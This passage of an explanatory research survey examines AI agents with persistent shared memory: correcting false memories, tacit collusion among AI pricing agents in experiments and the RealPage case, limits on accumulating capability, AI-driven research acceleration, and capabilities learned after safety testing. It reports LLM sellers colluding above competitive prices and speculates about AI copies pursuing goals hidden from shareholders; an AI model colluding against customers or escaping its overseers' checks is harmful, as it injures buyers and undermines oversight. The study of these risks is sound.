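Correcting the shared memory may not be enough if the error has already entered a conversation. Xiao and colleagues found that repairing the memory alone removed 70.2% of an error's remaining influence, repairing the conversation alone removed 27.5%, and repairing both removed 98.3%.

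A store can also reject the correction. When Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw with contradictory facts, its filter for near-duplicates rejected about half of the writes. Some of the rejected writes were duplicates, but a corrected fact often differs from the old one by a single word, so the filter can reject it as a duplicate too. When the store accepted both versions, the newer one replaced the older in all 90 cases.

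How well automatic deletion works depends on how accurately records are judged. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against the correct answers, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% because the model sometimes discarded good examples.

Expiry rules can remove entries without anyone judging whether they are correct, but they may keep the wrong ones. A rule that deletes unused entries would never remove the note about the payment tests, because agents keep using it. Xiong and colleagues found that deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 entries to 302 without hurting its accuracy, but frequent retrieval doesn't show that a record is correct. If someone had to recheck each entry by a fixed date,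 they would catch frequently used mistakes, though they would also have to check many entries that are still correct.

### Restricting who reads and writes

Limiting access reduces the number of agents a false record can mislead. An operator might keep a new lesson within one team until another agent has tested it, though the other teams would then have to wait even for a correct lesson. Limiting who can write to the memory also makes it harder for an attacker to plant a false record.

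The system has to apply such limits to every way of reaching a record. In MemClaw, an agent could retrieve another group's record without permission if it had the record's identifier. The company fixed this a day after the test, and in a new test all 36 such attempts failed.

Agents that are supposed to check each other should form their own judgments before they read the shared store. They will repeat some work, but if they agree, it won't be because they copied the answer from the store. An agent that hasn't read the note has a reason to look for the bug when the payment test fails.

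## Whether lasting, similar agents collude more easily

Collusion benefits the agents as a group and harms someone else, whereas agents with a common memory can all make the same mistake without any of them gaining from it. Suppose one agent writes code, another reviews it, and their operator scores both on how many changes get through. If the reviewer is lenient, both score well and the operator gets bad software. This is tacit collusion if the agents never explicitly agreed to it.

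Useful cooperation increases the agents' combined gains without harming anyone else, as when the reviewer explains a recurring mistake so that the writer stops making it. Parallel behavior may involve no cooperation, as when two filling stations raise their prices on the same day because oil has become more expensive. Collusion between copies is also easy to confuse with correlated errors, since a reviewer that shares the writer's blind spots will also approve bad changes. The operator could tell the two apart by scoring the reviewer on bugs found later instead of on approvals. Collusion should then become less common, while shared blind spots would remain.

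Lasting, similar agents might collude more easily because they deal with each other for a long time, reason alike, or have access to pooled information. These conditions don't have to occur together. Two copies of a model may meet only once, and two very different models may deal with each other for years.

### How a long future supports collusion

Game theorists study collusion with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For colluding sellers, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

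Repetition can change this. Suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, and cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects gets T once and P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

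With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.5. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for two sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They also show that a higher collusive price requires more patience because undercutting it is more profitable.

Suppose a pairing survives each round with probability s. If it ends, both players get new partners who know nothing about their past. Their expected payoff from those partners is the same whether they cooperated or defected, so it drops out of the comparison, and δs replaces δ. With δ = 0.6, cooperation fails at s = 0.8, where δs is 0.48, but is possible at s = 1, where δs is 0.6. It still isn't certain, because two players who expect each other to defect will both keep defecting.

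Departures matter less when partners meet more often. If two officials each have a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, their pairing has a 64% chance of lasting the year, so s is 0.64 for a contract they negotiate annually. If they deal weekly, s is about 0.99 per round, and turnover hardly affects their incentives. Pricing software may change prices many times a day, so using AI agents that never resign adds little to a seller's reasons to collude. The absence of turnover matters more in rare, valuable dealings.

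### Cooperation that outlives its members

The calculation with s assumes that nobody remembers a player's conduct after the pairing ends, but in organizations, people often do. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people with limited careers will cooperate more than a static model predicts if their organization continues indefinitely. For example, members may accept that colleagues close to retirement do little, but stop cooperating if a younger one does the same, so a younger member who does little risks losing a whole career's benefits. Because newcomers keep arriving, the organization never reaches a last round in which everyone would defect.

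Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved more generally that players with finite lives can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives are long enough and overlap for long enough. The outcome only has to benefit the players, so the result could apply to a bribery ring as well as a well-run hospital.

Such arrangements work only if members can find out who broke the rules. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2020) notes that the threat of exclusion or punishment is powerful in small groups, where people can observe each other accurately, and that large groups have less information about past behavior. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui 2001) examines the role of memory and communication when new members haven't witnessed what happened before they joined. AI agents can avoid much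 of this difficulty because a new agent can inherit an exact record of how each partner behaved. If the memory store stayed in place, an operator could replace every agent without changing the incentive to collude.

Experiments show that breaking up pairs of people can reduce bribery. The German federal government regularly rotates staff as a precaution against corruption. In Abbink's (2004) *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, participants played either potential bribers or public officials. When they were randomly matched with new partners every round, bribes were significantly lower than in fixed pairs and led officials to make fewer inefficient decisions.

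Later experiments suggest that rotation works mainly by making officials less reliable for those who bribe them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials who had received a bribe from a stranger returned the favor less often. German participants in the role of firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), rotation didn't reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them.

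These experiments compare pairs that never break up with pairs that break up every round, or roughly s = 1 with s = 0. Ordinary turnover puts s between the two, and close to 1 when pairs deal with each other often.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with AI models, which play 100 rounds against either one opponent or a changing series of them. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 for T, R and P, the threshold for cooperation is only a third. But agents with changing opponents also get no history of the opponent they face, so the design can't separate the effect of a lasting partner from the effect of memory. The models are also told to act like people with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

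### Expecting a copy to do the same

Agents that reason similarly could collude even if they meet only once. Suppose two copies of a model face the same choice, given identical text, and the software always selects the model's most likely answer. Both copies will then choose the same thing, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each. An agent that knows this seems to have a good reason to cooperate.

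Cooperating can be the better choice even if the two agents sometimes choose differently. If q is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, cooperating has an expected payoff of qR + (1 − q)S and defecting has an expected payoff of qP + (1 − q)T. With S = 0 and the other payoffs as before, cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Many decision theorists reject this calculation because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. They argue that defecting still gives an agent a better outcome, whatever its copy does. Defenders of the calculation reply that an agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will do, and that ignoring this evidence leaves both copies worse off.

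In practice, copies that work for rival sellers have different instructions and sales records, so q may be well below 1. Each copy also acts for a different principal, who would gain if it defected. An agent usually can't verify that its counterpart is a copy, since any program can state that it runs on the same model. Finally, similarity makes matching choices more likely whatever those choices are, so two copies inclined to defect will reliably both defect.

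Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how a model plays a game when told that it is playing against itself. In each of 20 rounds, two models received ten points and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so each contributed point left the giver 0.2 points worse off and the other player 0.8 points better off. The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. The real opponent was always a different model.

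The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when told that its opponent was itself. In these games, both models had the same instruction. The second version of the experiment reworded the instructions, stopped repeating who the opponent was, and no longer asked for reasons.

| Model | Common good, first version | Common good, second version | Own payoff, first version | Own payoff, second version |
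|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first version, models instructed to pursue their own payoff became more generous, and models instructed to pursue the common good became less so. Most of these differences disappeared in the second version, and some reversed. In a further test, four real copies of a model played together. When told that the others were copies, Sonnet 4 with the common-good instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 with the own-payoff instruction contributed less.

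This study shows that telling models they are playing against themselves can change their behavior, but not in a consistent direction. It never compares a real copy with a different model while keeping what the players are told the same. The game also has no outside victim, so it measures cooperation in general rather than collusion.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the real opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. Models with at least 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) always cooperated with each other, whether or not they were copies. A model with 8 billion parameters mostly defected, and every larger model paired with it ended up defecting in response.

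### What pricing experiments show

Pricing experiments are better evidence on collusion, because customers pay for the sellers' gains. These experiments use two benchmarks: the competitive price, at which no seller can earn more by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, at which the sellers' total profit is highest.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues studied sellers that used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and learns which ones earn the most over time. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one undercut the other, the other retaliated for a while before both returned to the high price. But the programs needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. Later critics showed that apparently collusive prices can also appear when programs haven't tried enough alternatives.

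Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 periods and its own notes. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. One version of the instructions stressed profit, and the other pointed out that lower prices usually increase sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions, but rose further under the first. In a 2026 replication with GPT-5.2 using the first version, prices averaged about 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.93.

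Fish and colleagues also changed what agents remembered. They returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's stored plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by an average of 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting a plan to undercut the rival instead lowered the price by about as much. The notes an agent carries over can therefore raise or lower its prices, though both effects were small.

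It is less clear whether the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. In runs with the profit-focused instructions, a change in the rival's price moved the agent's next price by about a tenth as much. Telling agents that early profit is better than late profit, which should make collusion harder, left the average price almost unchanged (1.685 instead of 1.689). Keppo and colleagues, however, found a strong effect when they gave agents a number for δ, the weight placed on future profit. Two agents with δ = 0.95 priced 22% above the competitive level, while two with δ = 0 priced at it. Agents may respond to an extreme number but ignore a mild preference stated in words.

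In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether copies of one model collude more than different models do. Each market had four sellers, each running on one of four low-cost models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. On Lee's index, 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Four Claude sellers scored 0.79, four Gemini sellers 0.72, four DeepSeek sellers 0.24 and four GPT sellers −0.15. The next table compares each mixed market's score with the average score of its models' single-model markets.

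| Sellers | Mixed market | Average of single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Overall, mixed markets scored 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive, and that result also becomes uncertain (p = 0.12) after correction for seven comparisons. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. Lee reports that pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of copies. Collusion depended much more on which models were in the market than on whether they were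 the same.

Copies started at the same high price without communicating, which might help them collude. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. But sharing a price doesn't guarantee high profits. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, every seller stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Customers paid more, and the sellers earned less than half the competitive profit. Pricing above the monopoly level was also the main cause of the GPT sellers' low score, since their prices drifted to an average of 2.62.

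After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five. By Lee's figures, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Agents that keep doing what has worked, as agents in other experiments did, could keep prices high without the threat of retaliation. More capable models might discover that undercutting is profitable, or get better at punishing it.

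In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, pairing different types of algorithm lowered prices more than pairing language models of different sizes. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one kept the price 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as two copies of the larger model did. A language model and a Q-learning program kept it only 2% to 8% above that level.

Four copies priced roughly as far above the competitive level as two did, though they took much longer to settle. Keppo and colleagues report that collusion weakens with more sellers because four copies had a markup of only 11%, but they measured it against the competitive price for two sellers. Lee puts the competitive price for four sellers in the same market at 1.33, which makes the markup about 23%.

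Lee cites a study of German filling stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that in local markets with two competitors, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The study doesn't establish that the competitors used the same software.

### Pooled information and the RealPage case

A seller can punish an undercut only if it notices. Keppo and colleagues extend the condition for collusion to a rival that detects undercutting with probability ρ:

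δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + ρ(R − P))

With the payoffs used earlier, the threshold is 0.5 if detection is certain, 0.67 if the chance of detection is one in two, and 0.8 if it is one in four.

In tests with two sellers, hiding the rival's past prices from one of them lowered prices from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. With GPT-5-mini, prices fell from 57% to 42% above the competitive level but stayed above the monopoly price. Only one seller lost access in these tests, so they don't show what would happen if neither could see the other's past prices.

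RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, is the best-known case involving pooled data. If one company receives data from competing landlords and advises all of them, the landlords don't need to watch each other, remember past conduct or run similar agents. Keppo and colleagues present their result as support for the theory behind the US Justice Department's information-sharing case against RealPage. But their sellers differed only in whether they could see each other's past prices, and none of them pooled confidential data through a common adviser.

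In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the biggest companies that own or run apartments, claiming that RealPage's software had helped landlords collude to raise rents. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements, according to a filing of October 15, 2026. The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their business practices, and the court has not decided who was right.

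RealPage has also settled with the federal government. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked a federal court in North Carolina to reject RealPage's argument that this settlement disposes of their own claims. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports that the property manager Willow Bridge has also settled with authorities in a North Carolina case. The settlements show that the defendants preferred to pay and change their practices rather than risk a trial, but don't establish that the software raised rents or when pooling competitors' data is illegal.

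### Whether copies share one goal

Patel argues for automated firms on the assumption that copies have no aims that conflict with the firm's. The pricing experiments show that identical weights don't guarantee this. Lee's DeepSeek sellers were copies, but each had instructions to maximize a different firm's profit. In half of their markets, they undercut each other a cent at a time until prices were close to the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different versions of the instructions, the agent whose version mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival.

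Copies of one model can also fail to cooperate when they have the same instructions. In the games among four copies of Llama 4 given only the rules, contributions fell toward zero by the end, even when the copies were told they were playing themselves. Each copy kept its own points, so it could gain at the others' expense.

A firm could avoid this by scoring all its copies on the firm's total profit, which these experiments don't test. But the firm would then have trouble telling which copy had done good work. If it instead scores sales agents on revenue and support agents on complaints, it gives copies of one model different goals, just as it would with people.

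Even copies that share a goal may not serve the firm's owners. In a footnote to *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel makes an exception for shareholders, who would know almost nothing compared with the AIs running the company. If those AIs pursued a goal of their own, having copies check each other would give shareholders little protection.

### Rotation, memory resets and separate data

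Rotation is practical inside a company, where the operator decides which agent reviews whose work. But if a replacement copy inherits notes on how to get along with a particular writer, the old arrangement can continue. To prevent this, the operator would have to withhold those notes, and would lose what the previous reviewer had learned about that writer's usual mistakes. Rotation is rarely possible between competing sellers, because a shop can't replace its rival with another.

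Memory resets could remove the record of past cooperation and retaliation, but they might not lower prices. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within 30 periods, so a reset every hundred periods would leave prices high most of the time. Resets could also raise prices, because Gemini and Claude sellers with no history opened above the monopoly price and usually came down only after seeing the results. None of these experiments tested regular resets, and an operator would have to weigh any benefit against the loss of useful lessons.

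Separating competitors' data has better support, from both the theory and the experiments of Keppo and colleagues. A developer that serves rival companies can give each its own memory store and keep confidential prices out of any shared store. Labels and instructions would be a weaker safeguard, since the agents that Hu and colleagues studied sometimes followed other users' preferences despite both. But separate stores can't prevent collusion through public prices. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, agents priced above the competitive level even though they had no access to each other's notes or profits.

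Requiring sellers to use different models does not reliably reduce collusion. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini sellers raised Lee's index from 0.24 to 0.73, but replacing two of four Claude sellers with DeepSeek sellers lowered it from 0.79 to 0.33. A regulator would have to test specific combinations of models and repeat the tests when developers released new ones.

Telling agents not to collude worked in one experiment but not in another. With such an instruction, two patient GPT-5-mini sellers cut their average price from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above their cost of 1.00 and well below the competitive price. In *Institutional AI*, a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but external enforcement did. Sellers that profit from high prices also have little reason to give their agents such an instruction, and outsiders may be unable to check whether they have.

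## Whether capability accumulates without limit

If AI agents never resign and their files never decay, they might keep improving for as long as they work. The equation for the knowledge stock shows when their experience would keep accumulating and when it would level off. But capability may not grow with experience, and researchers have begun using long runs of tasks to test whether it does.

### The ceiling that forgetting sets

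Suppose an organization gains the same amount of experience, q, in every period and retains a share λ of its stock, K. It loses (1 − λ)K per period, so the loss grows with the stock until it equals the gain:

(1 − λ)K = q, so K = q / (1 − λ)

An organization that starts with nothing has a stock of q(1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ) after t periods. The stock approaches a ceiling of q/(1 − λ), growing more slowly each period. The table uses q = 100.

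| Retention rate | Ceiling | Periods to reach 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 400 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 229 |
| 1 | None | Never |

Halving the loss doubles the ceiling, so small improvements matter a lot when λ is already high. They also make the ceiling harder to detect. If the periods are months, a team with λ at 0.99 has a stock of 2,143 after two years, and a team that loses nothing has 2,400. Only the first team will level off, but the difference would take many more years to become obvious.

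Estimates of λ for the shipyards and Lockheed ranged from 0.75 a month to possibly 1. An agent's stored notes don't fade, so its λ depends on how fast the work changes and what the operator deletes. It reaches 1 only if every lesson stays useful and available.

### What more agents add

If N agents pool their experience perfectly and never learn the same thing twice, they gain Nq per period and the ceiling rises to Nq/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.95, ten such agents level off at 20,000 instead of 2,000. If all ten learn exactly the same things, the ceiling stays at 2,000. When a share c of each agent's experience is common to all of them and the rest is unique, the ceiling is

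q × (c + N(1 − c)) / (1 − λ)

With c at 0.8, ten agents reach 5,600, less than three times what one would reach alone.

Agents also run out of new things to learn. Suppose a job has 1,000 lessons and each agent comes across a random 100 of them in a month. One agent learns 100, ten agents together learn about 651, and a hundred learn practically all 1,000. After that, more agents or more months add nothing unless the job changes. This limit applies even when λ is 1, because the formula counts experience, and most of the later experience repeats what the agents already know. Similarly, in the ShareMem experiment, other agents' experience stopped helping agents that already knew a website.

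### Why a larger stock may not make agents more capable

Even useful experience has diminishing returns. On a learning curve where labor per unit falls by 20% each time experience doubles, a team that has worked steadily for one year needs another year for the next 20% reduction, two more years for the one after that, and then four. The team keeps improving, but soon too slowly to notice.

Old experience can also slow adaptation when conditions change. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Wang (2026) simulated teams that had to choose between ways of organizing their work. While conditions were stable, accumulating evidence raised the net value of each task from 0.452 to 0.480. But when the ranking of the options reversed, the retained evidence delayed the switch to the better one.

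A large store is also harder to search, though how much this matters depends on the model. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that condenses an agent's lessons into guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2, the stronger model, kept improving with more guidelines, and its task completion rate rose by 9.5 percentage points with the full set of 191. A weaker model gained less from the full set than from a small selection. Better models may therefore be able to use more memory before it starts to hurt their performance.

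Finally, somebody has to check what goes into the store. To find contradictions, a checker might have to compare every pair of entries, which means 3,403 comparisons for 83 entries and 220,780 for 665. Searching for similar entries first avoids most of these comparisons, but can miss two rules that conflict but are worded differently.

Agents could do some of this checking, but judgment is one of their weaker areas. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Checking can also use more resources than it saves. In Wang's simulations, making more observations could reduce mistaken decisions and still leave the team worse off.

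### More agents or more experience

An operator with a fixed budget can run a larger team or let a smaller one learn for longer. Wu and colleagues compared teams of one, three, five and seven agents that accumulated memory over 16 research tasks. The table gives their overall scores for work and communication, which weight early tasks more heavily.

| Model | One agent | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
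| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.78 | 58.96 | 62.57 | 62.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.01 | 54.48 | 57.76 | 58.79 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 35.59 | 34.47 | 43.27 | 55.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.22 | 59.21 | 58.45 | 60.98 |

Smaller teams sometimes scored slightly higher than larger ones. Five Claude agents beat seven, and three Qwen3-32B agents beat five. Wu and colleagues conclude that a smaller team can do better in the long run if its memory helps it learn more from experience. But these gaps are under one point on 16 tasks, and the largest team scored highest with three of the four models. Every team also had memory, so the test can't show that memory caused the smaller teams' higher scores.

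The scores for the work alone are stronger evidence for small teams. Going from one agent to seven raised these scores by 1.1 points with Claude and 1.3 with DeepSeek, and lowered them by 0.6 with Qwen3-32B. Only Qwen3-next-80B improved a lot, by 14.8 points. The larger teams processed five to seven times as much text per task.

The benefits of experience were modest too. Over 100 tasks with DeepSeek, memory added an average of 1.7 points per task in coding and 3.2 in research. Two rival memory systems scored well below the same setup without memory. The benefit also depended on how often the system turned its records into general procedures. With Qwen3-32B on coding tasks, memory helped when the system did this every five tasks, but the team scored lower than it did without memory when the interval was two, ten or twenty.

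### The longest runs so far

In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol through a sequence of 450 software tasks. At intervals they froze each agent's memory and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks in the sequence and on 50 tasks it had never seen. Agents using either of two existing memory systems did better at first than an agent with no memory, but later did worse, while their memory stores kept growing.

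Song and colleagues' system, Hippo, kept its gains. It has an agent attempt each task eight times, compares the attempts, and draws a lesson from the differences. Before storing the lesson, it looks for related entries and deletes any that the new one replaces. After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, beating the better of the two older systems by 24 and 22 percentage points. Its memory held 83 entries, while theirs held 270 and 665. A version of Hippo that only added entries scored 14 points lower on the early tasks and 16 points lower on the unseen ones.

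The system that forgot the most therefore learned the most. This result fits the ceiling formula only if the stock is measured in useful experience rather than number of entries. A score on 50 tasks can easily be off by ten points, so the test shows that Hippo's advantage lasted, but not whether it was still growing.

Some apparent learning may come from extra attempts. On web tasks, Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 64.2% to 72.9%. Given eight attempts at each task on four of the five websites, the same model without memory solved 73.6% of them at least once. This comparison favors retrying because it assumes someone can recognize which attempt succeeded. Still, Song and colleagues argue that researchers should not credit a memory system with learning unless it beats plain retries under the same conditions.

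*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on a longer sequence of 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. Agents worked through them in one continuous stream, with fixed weights and a memory that carried over. Later levels build on earlier ones, and an agent that fails a level forfeits the rest of that task. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second submission when it failed.

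Those totals are weak evidence about whether the agent learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a 76% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 47% of all levels and complete about 25% of the tasks, which is close to the real result. But the levels get harder within each task, so the agent may have needed to learn to keep its chances steady.

Other runs gave mixed results. *Use and Disuse* (2026) extended several streams from 150 tasks to 300. On tool-use tasks, one memory system made modest further gains and another made almost none. In *Memory as Belief* (2026), a system that learns which memories are useful generally gained more in later stages, while some competing systems fell below the no-memory baseline at certain stages. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) measured how well a system predicts an agent's next steps. Its accuracy on household tasks rose quickly to about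 40% and then levelled off, but its accuracy on planning problems was still rising in the second half of the run.

Some of the measured gains continue, some level off and some reverse. All of this evidence comes from runs of a few hundred tasks, which a large company's agents might finish in a day.

### Gains from memory and gains from new weights

The most dramatic evidence that AI capability is growing has little to do with agents' memories. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's latest results, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

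This growth comes mainly from one model replacing another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent attempts each task in six independent runs, so nothing it works out in one run helps it in the next. METR then fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, but rose faster between Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

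A steady doubling of the time horizon also does not mean that each doubling is equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

Horizons also look much shorter on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't show that either measurement is wrong.

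METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR compares the models with people who are new to the work, such as freelancers. Most real jobs depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. A good memory could supply some of that context and make an agent much more useful in one company without changing its model's time horizon.

### The argument for runaway growth

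The argument that agents' capability could grow without limit has four premises: agents retain what they learn, pool it, apply it to new work, and use the resulting capability to build better agents.

Retention has the strongest support, because an operator can keep exact copies of its files for as long as it likes. The objection is that lessons go out of date even when the files are intact.

Pooling multiplies experience only if agents learn different things. An operator can arrange this by giving them different work, but then each lesson is relevant to fewer of the other agents.

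Reuse works in some experiments, such as the Relic study, where new software teams did better with rules inherited from an old team. However, Song and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing an agent's condensed experience with meaningless symbols did not consistently lower its success. Some systems that appear to reuse lessons may therefore benefit little from the lessons' content.

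Even if these three premises held completely, the gains could be large but finite. Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, estimated what would happen if young firms immediately became as productive as mature ones, and firms that would have failed early never opened. Output would rise by a factor of

(y × ℓ)^(1 − ν)

Here y is the size of mature business sites relative to the average, ℓ is their relative lifespan, and ν measures how far a firm can grow before extra workers add less. For American businesses more than 46 years old, y is about 3 and ℓ is about 7. With ν at 0.75, output would roughly double. If sites counted as mature after five years, output would rise by 22%. About a quarter of the increase comes from higher productivity and the rest from firms lasting longer. The estimate covers learning existing lessons faster and leaves out new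 discoveries, where reinvestment matters.

Reinvestment changes the arithmetic. Suppose that, on top of the steady q, agents gain extra experience each period equal to a share b of their stock, because more capable agents find better ways to learn. The ceiling becomes

K = q / (1 − λ − b)

With q at 100 and λ at 0.95, a b of 0.03 raises the ceiling from 2,000 to 5,000. At 0.05, b exactly offsets the loss and the ceiling disappears. At 0.06, the stock's growth eventually compounds at about 1% per period. Runaway growth therefore doesn't require perfect memory, and perfect memory without reinvestment adds only a steady 100 per period. So the argument depends mostly on how large b is and whether it stays that large as easy improvements run out.

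There is serious evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't fully examine this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence could be read in more than one way.

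In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. Clark argues that most AI research is methodical engineering, which models already do well, and that models may not need radical new ideas to improve themselves.

The strongest objection is that research also needs computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages: better models must do more research work, that work must add to the total research effort even if computing power is fixed, and the greater effort must produce better models. METR's assessment made Davidson much more confident about the first stage but only slightly more confident about the second. A doubling of speed rules out the view that computing power is already a severe limit, but it could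 become one later. Some improvements may also appear only when developers train larger models.

Nearly all this evidence concerns agents that help people train new models. An agent could in principle build on its own gains through memory alone, by getting better at selecting and organizing its lessons. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) presents this as a route to recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the next one easier. It also acknowledges that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Runaway growth is therefore much more realistic in the development of new models than in a fixed model that keeps adding to its memory.

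### What an agent learns after its safety test

An agent's new capabilities can go unexamined even if they don't grow very fast. Developers usually test a model before they release it, but an agent with a memory can later learn to do something it couldn't do in the test.

Song and colleagues describe one case in which this happened abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol had to create a project on a code-hosting site and add other people to it, but it often followed a link labeled as an invitation to collaborators that led only to documentation. After comparing eight attempts, only one of which had succeeded, Hippo stored a note on where to find the real membership page and how to confirm that everyone was on the list. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts without memory and succeeded in all eight with the new note.

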